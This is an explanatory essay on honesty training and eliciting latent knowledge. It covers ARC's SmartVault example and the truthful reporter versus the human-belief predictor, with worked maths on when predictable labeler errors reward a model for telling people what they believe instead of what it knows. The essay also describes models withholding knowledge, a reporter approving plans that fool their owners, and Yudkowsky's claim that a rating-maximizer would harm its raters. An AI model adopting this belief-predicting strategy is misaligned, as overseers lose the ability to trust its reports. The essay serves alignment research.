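# Labeler error rates and the point at which honesty training selects for predicting human belief

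## What is honesty training, and what else could it teach?

Honesty training is any method of adjusting an AI model so that it says what it believes is true. Most methods use supervised learning. Developers collect questions, pair each with the answer they want, and adjust the model until it gives those answers. They hope the habit will carry over to questions for which nobody has supplied an answer. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) call a model honest when the text it generates is true to the best of its knowledge, and call a statement a lie when the model believes it is false. Of the methods they compared for making lying language models honest, further training on general examples of non-deceptive behavior was among the best.

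People usually supply the answers used in honesty training. A person's answer states what that person believes, which is normally true, so a model could learn either to report the facts or to predict people's beliefs. A model that predicts people's beliefs will look honest as long as those beliefs are right.

### Labels and training loss

The answer attached to a training question is its label. A labeler is whoever supplies it: a person, or another model standing in for one. When the model under training meets a question, it spreads probability over the possible answers, and the training loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the labels. In the most common version, the loss over N questions is

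L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a question together with whatever the model sees alongside it, yᵢ is the label, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to that label. Suppose the label is "yes". A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.11 on that question, and a model that gave it 0.1 incurs about 2.3. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, works out which small changes to the model's internal parameters would lower the loss, makes them, and starts again with more questions.

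The formula doesn't include the true answer. If the labeler wrote "yes" and the truth is "no", a model that gave "no" a 90% probability still receives a loss of 2.3, and gradient descent pushes it toward "yes".

### Knowing without saying

Language models are first trained to continue text, and the most likely continuation is not always the one that the model's own information supports. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the imaginary example of a model that is asked what happens if you break a mirror. It answers that you get seven years of bad luck, because text about broken mirrors tends to continue that way. When it is then asked whether the bad luck is real, it answers that this is only a superstition. Measurements on real models suggest the same problem.

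*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. It defined knowledge as how often a model ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. The ranking came either from the probabilities the model gives to words or from a simple linear classifier that read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Ranking by activations was better in all three models, by a relative average of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The classifier had learned from about 2,000 other questions with known answers, so "knowledge" in this experiment means information that a simple readout can recover.

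Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found something closer to withholding in the everyday sense. Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trains them to censor certain political subjects, often state falsehoods about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong but occasionally answer correctly. Further training on general honesty data, unrelated to those subjects, made truthful responses more common but did not eliminate the false ones.

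### The SmartVault

The standard example of how honesty training might go wrong comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. It describes the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. An AI system operates the actuators. Its core is a predictor, a network that forecasts what the vault's camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose forecast footage looks good to people.

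Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge only the footage. One sequence might keep the thieves out, while another might let them take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on the pedestal. People would approve the footage from either sequence.

The predictor, however, must have processed the two sequences differently, because it could correctly predict what a hacked camera would show only by taking the hack into account. ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, but this fits one of its informal signs of knowledge, which is that some feature of the network's computation tracks the fact in question and improves the network's predictions.

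To get at this knowledge, ARC considers adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still there?" For training data, people label cases in which a weak AI runs the vault, so they can understand everything that happens and any tampering is obvious. ARC hopes that a reporter which answers these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones, since the predictor has already worked out what is happening and the reporter only has to put it into words. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, had described much the same plan earlier in 2021 in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, where he called it the "naive training strategy".

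### Two reporters that fit the same labels

ARC supposes that the predictor and the labeler both reason with Bayes nets, so that it can say exactly what a reporter might compute. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached. The predictor fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the proposed actions, computes probabilities for the values of all the others, and uses the result to predict the later footage. The labeler has a different net, made of familiar variables, and infers their values after watching the footage and seeing the actions. Real networks are much messier, but ARC defends the simplification by arguing that a training method meant to work in every case should at least work in this one.

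A truthful reporter translates from the predictor's net into the labeler's. In ARC's example, the predictor has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The labeler has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The truthful reporter finds the diamond among those points, checks which of the labeler's values covers that position, and answers accordingly. ARC calls this reporter the direct translator, and Christiano called it the "intended policy" in an earlier essay.

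A human-belief predictor takes from the predictor only what a labeler could see, which is the earlier footage, the actions and the forecast footage. It runs the labeler's own inference on them and gives the answer the labeler would have reached, ignoring the rest of what the predictor worked out. ARC calls this the human simulator. Christiano's term, "instrumental policy", is somewhat broader, since it covers any policy that answers well only because good answers keep the loss low.

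The two texts also differ on where the imitation of human reasoning comes from. Christiano's essay mainly concerns a model that already has to predict people to do its main job and can reuse that ability to answer questions. In ARC's version, the reporter can reason like a person even if the predictor contains no model of people. The reporter also doesn't need to be trying to please anyone. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a commentary on ARC's work, describes a reporter that interprets the footage much as a human would, without using the predictor's conclusions.

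On an ordinary day, the diamond sits on its pedestal and the camera shows it there. The truthful reporter looks up the diamond's position in the predictor's net and answers "yes". The human-belief predictor predicts that someone watching would think the diamond is safe, and also answers "yes". Both would answer "no" if the camera clearly showed the diamond being stolen.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of outside proposals for solving the problem, compares the ordinary case with one in which a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera to keep showing the old scene. The footage is identical, so the human-belief predictor still answers "yes" after the theft, while the truthful reporter answers "no". If the vault's owners use the answers to choose among plans, a human-belief predictor will approve exactly those plans that would have fooled them anyway.

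Researchers have since built systems that resemble the reporter. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer plain-language questions about them. In one demonstration, the examined model played Taboo, giving hints toward a secret word without saying it, and the oracle named the word. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) added an "observer" role to a language model. The observer answers questions about what the model's ordinary assistant role has done or will do. It shares the model's weights, as ARC's reporter shares the predictor's computation.

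The observer averaged 0.907 on tests for lying, flattery and cheating, compared with 0.864 for honesty training. The score is roughly the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen case of misbehavior as more suspicious than a harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The result is encouraging, but it does little to solve the SmartVault problem, because the observer's training answers came from sampling the assistant and checking what it did. People can't label the missing diamond that way if they can only check the hacked camera.

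### Truth, belief and label

An honest answer can still be false, since the model's belief can differ from the truth. The labeler's belief can differ from both. Suppose four intruders entered the vault and the footage shows two of them. The model infers a third because a door opened when neither of the visible two was near it, but it has no evidence of the fourth. The labeler, who did not notice the door open, believes there were two and writes that down. A truthful reporter answers "three", which is the model's belief. A human-belief predictor answers "two" and matches the label. Honesty training cannot get the answer "four" from a model that does not know about the fourth intruder.

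*Spilling the Beans* (2025) includes an experiment that similarly separates truth from belief. The method trains a language model to say truthfully, in a follow-up turn, whether its previous answer was true, in the hope that this honesty will spread to other situations. The experiment used very hard exam questions that the model got wrong in all ten trials, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Honesty mostly failed to spread when the training admissions were true but contradicted what the model believed. Much of the spread, though not all, returned when the admissions matched the model's mistaken belief instead.

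A label that differs from the model's belief can therefore harm honesty training even when the label is correct. The disagreement rate is the share of training questions on which the label and the model's belief differ. Labelers' mistakes are one source of disagreement, and the argument about human-belief predictors depends on this source.

### An account of failure in three steps

One account of when honesty training fails attributes the failure to labelers' mistakes. It gives no role to strategic capability, which is a model's ability to recognize that it is in training and plan around the training for a later goal. The account has three steps, and only the first is an established published argument.

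1. Predicting the labeler gains an advantage in training loss only where the labeler is wrong. Christiano and colleagues make the core of this argument: a human-belief predictor copies a labeler's mistake and a truthful reporter does not, so the mistake favors the human-belief predictor. If the labeler never errs, the two have identical loss, and the choice between them falls to inductive bias, the training method's preference among behaviors that fit the data equally well. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* specifies that the errors must be predictable, meaning that the model could foresee them from the input. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, apply similar reasoning to current language models, which can cut a lot of loss by learning a simple rule such as agreeing with the user when the feedback systematically rewards it.

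2. Predictable errors become more common as the knowledge gap widens, that is, as the model comes to know more in a domain than its labelers do. A labeler who has never heard of a certain way to hack a camera will miss it every time, and a model that understands both the hack and the labeler can foresee the miss. ARC's scenario assumes something of the kind. It restricts training to easy questions because on the hard ones human evaluators "would often answer incorrectly". Turning that into a general relation between error rates and knowledge is an inference.

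3. The knowledge gap differs from one domain to another, so honesty training could break down in one domain while it still works in the next. A model might be far ahead of its labelers on how proteins fold and behind them on what was said in their own office last week. This step is also an inference, and neither Christiano nor ARC has put it forward. ARC's stated fear is of something more abrupt: methods that depend on AI being unable to outsmart people "may break down very rapidly" as AI becomes superhuman in key domains.

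## When does predicting human belief fit the labels better than telling the truth?

Training loss depends only on the answers a reporter gives. If a truthful reporter and a human-belief predictor give the same answer to a question, they incur the same loss on it, whatever the label is. The labels can therefore favor one of them only on questions where their answers differ, which are the questions where the model believes one thing and expects the labeler to write another.

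### The unnoticed chair

Christiano illustrates this with a person who looks briefly around a room to count the chairs and misses one behind something else. People who later study a video of the room more carefully also miss it and conclude that the original count was right.

Suppose the room holds six chairs and the label is "five". If the model's representation of the room also has only five chairs, its truthful reporter and its human-belief predictor both answer "five", so the label favors neither.

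Now suppose the model knows about the sixth chair, perhaps because it saw someone carry the chair in, but doesn't realize that something blocked the labeler's view. The truthful reporter answers "six". The human-belief predictor expects the labeler to have counted properly, so it also answers "six", and neither answer matches the label.

The label favors prediction only if the model knows about the chair and can foresee that the labeler will overlook it. In that case, the truthful reporter answers "six" and is penalized, while the human-belief predictor answers "five". Christiano therefore worries only about errors whose cause the model understands. He hopes to collect labels that aren't wrong in any way the model could identify, which is a weaker requirement than having no errors at all.

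### Which labels favor which reporter

On a yes-or-no question, the label, the model's own belief, and the answer the model expects from the labeler can each be right or wrong, which makes eight cases.

| Label | Model's belief | Answer the model expects from the labeler | Result | Label favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Both match | Neither |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Only the truthful reporter matches | Truthful reporter |
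| Right | Wrong | Right | Only the predictor matches | Human-belief predictor |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Both miss | Neither |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Both miss | Neither |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Only the predictor matches | Human-belief predictor |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Only the truthful reporter matches | Truthful reporter |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both match | Neither |

Predicting human belief fits the labels better than telling the truth in two of the eight cases. In one, the labeler makes a mistake that the model predicts, as in the chair example. In the other, the labeler is right and the model is wrong, but the model correctly predicts the label. The second case is an exception to the claim that predicting human belief gains only where labelers are wrong, and how much it matters depends on whether a sensible model could ever be in that position.

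A label that repeats the model's own mistake never favors the human-belief predictor, but it still does harm by reinforcing that mistake. *SIMIT* (2026), which presents a self-improvement method for image-and-text models, compares sources of training answers by how much their errors overlap with the model's existing errors. Two sources that are wrong equally often can have different effects, because one may repeat more of the model's mistakes. Honesty training on labels that repeat those mistakes would produce a model that sincerely reports something false.

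### The break point

Suppose each reporter gives a single answer to each question, with a loss of 1 if the answer differs from the label and 0 if it matches. Three quantities then decide which reporter does better:

- a is the disagreement rate between the labels and the model's beliefs.
- q is the probability that the human-belief predictor foresees the label on questions where the two differ.
- s is its miss rate on all the other questions, where label and belief agree.

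The truthful reporter always states the model's belief, so its average loss is a. The human-belief predictor misses some labels of each kind, and its average loss is a(1 − q) + (1 − a)s. Subtracting the second from the first gives the predictor's advantage:

advantage = aq − (1 − a)s

The term aq counts the labels that it matches and the truthful reporter misses. The term (1 − a)s counts the labels that it misses by expecting a mistake nobody made. The two are equal at the break point:

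a = s / (q + s)

With the illustrative values q = 0.8 and s = 0.01, the break point is 0.01/0.81, or about 1.2%. In a set of 10,000 questions, these values give the following numbers of missed labels on either side of the break point.

| | a = 1% | a = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter, total misses | 100 | 200 |
| Human-belief predictor, misses where label and belief differ | 20 | 40 |
| Human-belief predictor, misses elsewhere | 99 | 98 |
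| Human-belief predictor, total misses | 119 | 138 |

Telling the truth fits the labels better at a disagreement rate of 1%, but predicting human belief fits them better at 2%. When s is small, the break point is roughly s/q, so it depends heavily on how often the predictor predicts mistakes that don't happen. Cutting s from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the break point to about 0.12%, or 12 questions in 10,000.

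A predictor with a good model of its labelers would rarely lose in this way. If labelers overlook hidden chairs 30% of the time, a predictor that always predicts the oversight will do worse than the truth, but a better one will give the correct count because labelers usually get these questions right. If they overlook hidden chairs 60% of the time, the better predictor will predict the oversight and match 60 labels in 100, while the truthful reporter matches 40. A predictor that departs from the model's belief only when the label is more likely than not to differ from it can't do worse than the truthful reporter on average, unless it misjudges its labelers.

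If a predictor of human belief never predicts a labeling error where the label is correct, s is zero and the break point is also zero. A single predictable error in the training data is then enough to give it a lower loss than telling the truth.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a formal version of this result. They describe training with a causal influence diagram, which is a Bayes net with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for the score it receives. An evaluator makes its best guess at the true answer, and the agent scores 1 if it gives the same answer and 0 if it doesn't. The evaluator makes a "learnable mistake" if, on some training question,

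argmax P(E = y | x) ≠ argmax P(Y = y | x)

where x is everything the agent can see, E is the evaluator's answer, Y is the true answer, and argmax picks out the most probable value of y. In other words, the answer that the evaluator will most likely give is not the answer that is most likely true. Their theorem states that if this happens in training, every agent that performs optimally there is dishonest. The proof takes two steps. An optimal agent gives the evaluator's likeliest answer, since that earns the score. An agent this capable also has accurate beliefs about its environment, so it believes the other answer.

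The theorem describes an ideal agent, and gradient descent may produce one that is far from ideal. The theorem also doesn't specify how an agent arrives at its answers. For example, a reporter could leave chairs behind sofas out of its count, matching the labels, and tell the truth about everything else, including whether a diamond is missing. Such a rule is simple to learn if labelers make only one kind of mistake. But if they make thousands of kinds, a general model of what labelers notice and believe may be simpler than thousands of separate exceptions, and that model is what makes a human-belief predictor dangerous on new questions.

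### Random slips and predictable errors

Some labeling errors have nothing to do with the question, as when a labeler presses the wrong key. Suppose labelers make such errors on a share e of yes-or-no questions and otherwise answer correctly. If the truth is "yes", the label will be "yes" with probability 1 − e. As long as e is below 50%, "yes" is the best guess at the label, so the human-belief predictor and the truthful reporter will both answer "yes" and miss the same labels.

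With more than two possible answers, telling the truth can still fit the labels best at an even higher rate of slips. If there are four options and the slips fall evenly on the three wrong ones, the true answer remains the most likely label until slips exceed 75%. *SIMIT* cites a similar 2013 result by Natarajan and colleagues, that errors unrelated to the input leave the best answer unchanged even when they are fairly common.

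Predictable errors have a different effect because they cluster in recognizable kinds of question. Suppose labelers are right on 98% of all questions but always overlook a chair behind a sofa. Their error rate on questions about such chairs is 100%, so the best guess at the label is the wrong count. The 50% limit applies to each recognizable kind of question separately, so predicting human belief can fit the labels better than telling the truth even when the overall error rate is low.

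Human mistakes tend to cluster. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) warns that models' robustness to random label errors doesn't extend to human errors, because human errors correlate with the text being labeled and a model can learn the pattern. To create realistic test data, the paper imitates several sources of human error. One method inserts every label on which a particular annotator disagreed with the final label, which captures that person's habits. Another inserts a crowd's majority vote where it differs from the final label, which captures difficulties that many people share. A model might predict the shared errors from the text alone, but to predict one annotator's habits it would also need some clue to who wrote the label.

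Adding labelers reduces errors from independent slips but does little about errors the labelers share. If three labelers each slip independently on 5% of yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is wrong on about 0.7%. But if they are asked whether a room contains a chair, and a sofa hides the chair from all three, the vote is wrong every time.

Real training data will contain both kinds of error, and the mix matters as much as the total. Suppose half of the disagreements in the example with a 2% disagreement rate are random slips, so q falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The break point then rises to about 2.4%, which is above the disagreement rate, so telling the truth fits the labels better again.

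### When the reporter gives probabilities

Language models usually train on the logarithmic loss L, which scores probabilities and not single answers. Let h be the probabilities with which labelers would give each answer to a question, and let p be the probabilities that a reporter gives to those answers. The reporter's expected loss on the question is

H(h) + D(h ‖ p)

H(h) is the entropy of the labelers' answers, which measures how unpredictable they are. D(h ‖ p) = Σ h log(h/p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if p equals h and grows as the two move apart. Both reporters pay the same entropy, so it cancels when their losses are compared. Writing t for the truthful reporter's probabilities and b for the human-belief predictor's, the predictor's advantage is

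advantage = average over questions of [D(h ‖ t) − D(h ‖ b)]

If the predictor knows exactly how labelers answer, the second divergence is zero, and the truthful reporter can at best tie.

This loss is "proper" in the statistical sense, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they really hold. As Friedl and colleagues point out, proper scoring requires the true outcome as an input. Honesty training uses a label instead, so a reporter does best by giving its honest probabilities for the label rather than for the true outcome.

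Random slips matter a little more under this loss. Suppose labelers answer 5% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. A truthful reporter might assign the answer the model believes a probability of 99.9%, or only 95% to allow for the slips. The average losses per question below assume that the model's beliefs are correct and that the predictor knows its labelers perfectly.

| | Errors fall at random | The model can foresee every error |
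|---|---|---|
| Truthful reporter giving 99.9% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Truthful reporter giving 95% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Human-belief predictor | 0.20 | 0 |

If the errors are random, the truthful reporter can remove its whole disadvantage by lowering its stated confidence. It then understates the model's confidence, but its best guess is still what the model believes, which is all that honesty requires under the definition Friedl and colleagues use. If the errors are foreseeable, lowering its confidence doesn't help it catch up. The predictor can identify which 5% of the labels will be wrong, and a truthful reporter can't use that information without answering those questions untruthfully.

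### Hedges, conventions and ambiguous questions

Labels can differ from a truthful answer without being wrong. One labeler writes "about five" where another would write "five", or counts a bench as a chair. If the loss depends on an exact match, a reporter that predicts these habits has an advantage over one that doesn't. Christiano and colleagues count any arbitrariness in people's answers as an imperfection that lets the human simulator reach a lower loss.

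A truthful reporter can also learn many of these conventions. ARC's direct translator already expresses the model's beliefs in the labeler's categories, and using the labeler's definition of a chair is not dishonest. The conventions that a truthful reporter can learn favor predicting human belief only until it learns them.

Hedged labels are harder for a truthful reporter to match, because a hedge depends on how sure the labeler was. Suppose the vault footage is dim and the labeler writes that the diamond is probably there, while the model is certain that it is. The label isn't wrong, but to match the word "probably", a reporter has to work out what the labeler could see, which is much of what a human-belief predictor does.

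Ambiguous questions can have a similar effect. If the diamond is in the vault's doorway, whether it is "in the vault" depends on how the labeler reads the question, and a reporter can fit the labels better by predicting that reading. Friedl and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by assuming that every question refers to one variable in a language that people and the agent share.

Christiano and colleagues propose fixing this with a more forgiving loss. For each answer A, the training process generates an alternative A′, and A receives a loss of 1 only if a person judges it unambiguously worse than A′. "About five" and "five" would then both receive a loss of 0. They note a difficulty with probabilities. If the diamond stays in the vault, it isn't obvious that a reporter that gave this a 10% chance did unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90%. They don't consider the difficulty fundamental,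 since one can estimate a model's probabilities by drawing many samples from it. With this kind of loss, a truthful reporter incurs a loss only when a person is confident and mistaken, so the original claim about labeler error is nearly correct.

### When the labeler knows more than the model

Labelers often know things that a model doesn't. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalyzed earlier research in which people seemed to oversee AI models successfully with simple methods. They conclude that those results were probably due in part to people knowing things the models didn't, and that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

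Suppose a model has seen an office calendar and believes that Tuesday's meeting took place. The labeler was there and knows that someone canceled it. A truthful reporter would answer "yes" when asked whether the meeting took place, but the label is "no". Predicting the labeler's belief would fit this label better only if the model could foresee the "no". But if the model expects that answer from a labeler it considers reliable, it has good evidence that the meeting didn't happen and should revise its own belief.

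Elementary probability shows how strong this pressure is. For any model with consistent probabilities,

P(truth is "no") ≥ P(label is "no") + P(label is correct) − 1

If the model is 90% sure that the label will be "no" and 95% sure that the label will be correct, it must be at least 85% sure that the meeting did not happen. Its truthful reporter then also answers "no", so predicting the label no longer has an advantage.

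A consistent model can believe one answer and expect the label to give another only if it thinks the labeler may be wrong. The less certain the model is of the answer, the smaller that chance of error can be. On a yes-or-no question, it must be at least the difference between the probability that the label is "yes" and the probability that the truth is "yes". For example, a model might think there is a 40% chance that someone tampered with the camera and a 60% chance that a cautious labeler will write "tampered". It then expects the label "tampered" but believes there was no tampering, and the probability it gives to a labeling error can be as low as 20%. On close questions like this, a labeler's slight tendency toward caution is enough to make a reporter that tells the truth and one that predicts human belief give different answers.

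The model can also misjudge the labeler, which can give prediction an advantage even when the labeler makes no mistakes. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes. Their calls are always correct, but when they report that a player was onside, the referee honestly but wrongly rules the goal offside. If the linesmen's calls were the labels, the referee would match more of them by repeating the calls than by giving an honest opinion.

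Training on such labels might correct the model's belief, and a truthful reporter would then match them too. But in the *Spilling the Beans* experiment, training on true answers that the model disbelieved mostly failed to teach honesty, which suggests that this correction is unreliable. Actual language models may also lack the consistency that the inequality assumes. A model may have learned from text how experts answer a type of question but not use that knowledge when giving its own answer.

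Predicting human belief fits the labels better than telling the truth wherever the label differs from the truthful reporter's answer in a way the model can foresee. Labeler error is one of several causes of such differences, so the word "only" is slightly too strong. That error should become the main cause as models learn more than their labelers, provided training doesn't penalize harmless differences in wording.

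### Yudkowsky's strawberry and ARC's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related argument several years before ARC's report. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, a short article last edited in 2016, he imagines teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places various objects in front of the AI's webcam. Another, called User2, presses a button when they see what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal, and the button presses serve as labels.

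A chain of causes leads to each label. A farm grows a strawberry, someone puts it on the pedestal, User2 sees it, User2 judges that it is a strawberry, and User2 presses the button. The developers want the AI to learn the concept of a strawberry, which comes early in the chain. Yudkowsky argues that concepts from later in the chain will fit the labels better if the AI is smart enough to understand them. "Whatever makes User2 think of a strawberry" covers every real strawberry that User2 recognizes, as well as a plastic one that fools User2.

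Predicting "whatever gets the button pressed" fits the labels even better than predicting human belief. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, User2 slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. User2 never believed that the scarf was a strawberry, so even a perfect predictor of human belief would miss this label. To fit it, an AI would have to learn that odd labels are more likely when there is a banana peel on the floor. A model that can see the floor could at least partly predict the slip, which would otherwise be random to it. As a model observes and understands more, it can predict more of the errors, so labels that once did little harm could begin to favor predicting the labels over telling the truth.

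Yudkowsky concludes that, in the limit of advanced intelligence, the best possible classifier of the labels will always take User2 into account. He made the point again in 2022, in item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He writes that people who rate an AI's outputs make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best explanation of their ratings includes the errors. He presents this as a fact about the world that no training method can change. He adds that an AI which perfectly learned and maximized those ratings would kill the people giving them. That much larger claim is about what a powerful system would do to get high ratings, and it doesn't follow from the comparison of losses alone.

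The earlier article is less pessimistic about finding a solution. Yudkowsky suggests that an algorithm might detect when its concept of a strawberry has started to include facts about User2, or that strong regularization could keep those facts separate. He also proposes testing such methods on a toy system in which the stand-in for User2 makes regular mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues agree with Yudkowsky about what the labels reward, and write that avoiding the problem "in some sense" requires zero systematic error. They disagree with him about how much this matters, and give several reasons for working on inductive bias first. They think there are many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors. Training could also produce a human simulator even if the data contained no errors, so clean data alone wouldn't be enough. Finally, a method whose inductive bias favored the truthful reporter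 on perfect data would still favor it with a small number of errors, an allowance they call a "margin of error".

The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky describes the best fit to the labels and ARC describes what a real training process would find. A few foreseeable errors can make a human-belief predictor the better fit without making it the reporter that gradient descent produces. ARC expects that too many errors would overwhelm any inductive bias, so its reply depends on how much better the human-belief predictor fits. It doesn't estimate this margin, and says that without an estimate it would be hard to know whether imperfect data are a serious obstacle.

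## How many labeling errors can training tolerate?

The break point of about 1.2% came from comparing fit alone. How many errors training can tolerate also depends on how strongly the method prefers the truthful reporter. Comparing that preference with the labels requires a common unit, usually the bit.

### A head start measured in bits

Suppose that, before seeing any labels, a training method is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely to produce the truthful reporter as the human-belief predictor. Each bit is a factor of two, so the truthful reporter starts 10 bits ahead. Such a lead could come from simplicity. A method that favors behaviors with short descriptions might give a behavior that takes k bits to describe a starting probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, so each bit saved in the description would double the odds.

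Training loss comes in the same unit. A reporter that gives a label probability p has a loss of −log₂ p bits, which is also the length of the code that someone would need to transmit the label using the reporter's predictions. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use this equivalence to measure how much a model learns from fine-tuning. By Bayes' rule, the truthful reporter's lead after N labels is

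lead = B − Σ log₂ [b(yᵢ) / t(yᵢ)]

where B is its head start in bits, and b(yᵢ) and t(yᵢ) are the probabilities that the human-belief predictor and the truthful reporter give to label yᵢ. On average, each label takes away the predictor's advantage in loss, converted to bits.

Suppose the truthful reporter starts 1,000 bits ahead, and each predictable error gives the predictor 5 bits, meaning that the predictor assigned the mistaken label 32 (2⁵) times the probability that the truthful reporter did. If the two score equally on every other label, 200 such errors use up the lead. Developers reach 200 errors after 20,000 labels at an error rate of 1%, and after 200,000 labels at 0.1%. Making labelers ten times more accurate therefore lets developers collect ten times as many labels, but the lead still disappears after 200 errors.

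A yes-or-no label can supply 5 bits of information. If only one of many candidate rules predicts a certain label, seeing that label rules out all the others. Donoway and colleagues say people often mistakenly believe that such a label can supply at most one bit.

The error rate still determines whether more labels favor the truthful reporter. Below the break point, every additional batch of labels increases its lead. Above that point, more labels reduce the lead, and enough of them eliminate the truthful reporter's initial advantage.

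A flat 5 bits per error is also a simplification, because a rare error costs the truthful reporter more than a common one. If 1% of labels on yes-or-no questions are wrong, the best a truthful reporter can do is to give its answers a probability of 99%. If only 0.1% are wrong, it can go up to 99.9%, but it then pays more each time a label contradicts it. Against a predictor that foresees every label, its average loss in bits is

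−r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

where r is the error rate. The table compares this case with the flat 5 bits, again for a head start of 1,000 bits.

| Error rate | Labels needed at 5 bits per error | Labels needed against a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 (200 errors) | about 12,400 (124 errors) |
| 0.1% | 200,000 (200 errors) | about 87,700 (88 errors) |

### Which reporter starts ahead?

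The example gave the truthful reporter the initial advantage, but the human-belief predictor could just as well have it. Christiano once imagined a model whose knowledge of the world takes a trillion bits to describe, with a small extra component, called a head, that turns this knowledge into answers. In his made-up numbers, the "instrumental" head, which predicts what people will write, takes 1,000 bits to describe, and the "intended" head, which answers honestly, takes 10,000.

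The instrumental head is simpler to specify because a world model that good already contains a detailed account of people. The head only has to point to the part that represents what they will put in the training set. The intended head needs rules for expressing everything in the world model in ordinary language, and Christiano saw no obvious way to compress those rules.

With these figures, the human-belief predictor starts 9,000 bits ahead. If both reporters give the same answers to the training questions, even perfect labels don't reduce that lead, so honesty training fails without any labeling errors. Enough predictable errors will also make it fail, but they aren't necessary. Each label on which the truthful reporter is right and the predictor is wrong reduces the lead by 5 bits, so it would take 1,800 such labels to eliminate it.

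Christiano suggested a way for the honest head to offset the complexity it adds. Training would first settle both heads and half of the world model, leaving out the facts about how people answer questions. It would then fill in the rest, accepting only versions in which the two heads agree on a set of carefully labeled questions. Most imaginable humans would not use language correctly, so a description of correct usage rules out most ways of completing the world model. The honest head's description of language therefore supplies part of the description of people.

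If N stands for the trillion bits, the first stage takes N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second would normally take N/2, but if only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible completions makes the heads agree, requiring agreement reduces that by 10,000 bits. The total is N + 1,000, exactly what the human-belief predictor needs alone. Even if the scheme works, it only removes the predictor's advantage and does not give the truthful reporter one. Christiano himself thought it unlikely that many of the specifics would hold up.

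Researchers have measured how many bits some related changes to language models take. *Bits That Count* compares bringing out an ability a model already has with teaching it a new one. Bringing out an existing ability often took only a few bits of information from a single example, orders of magnitude less than teaching a new one. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that adjusted 13 numbers, or 208 bits in total, in a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5. The model then solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of school-level math questions.

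If a language model can already answer honestly, training it to do so might require far fewer than 10,000 bits. But a model trained on human writing has also been trained extensively to predict what people will write, so the human-belief predictor might require just as few. Neither experiment compares the two, and it remains unclear which would require fewer bits in a real model.

### Why more data can make things worse

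Christiano concluded that training will end up with the instrumental model, however good the inductive bias is, if developers keep collecting data indefinitely, sometimes make mistakes and do nothing clever about them. The inductive bias gives the honest model a fixed advantage, while the instrumental model's advantage from predicting errors grows with every batch of labels.

For neural networks the head start may not be quite fixed. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) uses a result from the statistical theory of such models, in which the log odds between two kinds of solution, U and V, are approximately

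log odds = Δℓ · n + Δλ · log n

Here n is the number of training examples, Δℓ is the difference in average loss, and Δλ is the difference in a measure of complexity. The preference for simplicity grows only logarithmically with the data. Going from 20,000 examples to 200,000 multiplies the loss term by ten and the complexity term by about 1.2. With enough data, even a small but consistent advantage in fit outweighs the preference for simplicity.

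Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested similar accounting on real networks in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. In one version of the task, a network could rely on the digit's shape, a fairly simple but imperfect rule. It could do better by also learning a set of tiny watermarks along the edge of the images, which showed how the labels in an image's group tended to deviate from the shape rule. For each rule, they estimated the number of bits needed to learn it and added the number needed to encode the labels with it. They then predicted how large the training set had to be for the rule that included the watermarks to have the smaller total.

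The networks relied mainly on shape when the training set was moderate in size and switched to the watermarks when it was large. Adding more watermark patterns to learn delayed the switch. Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

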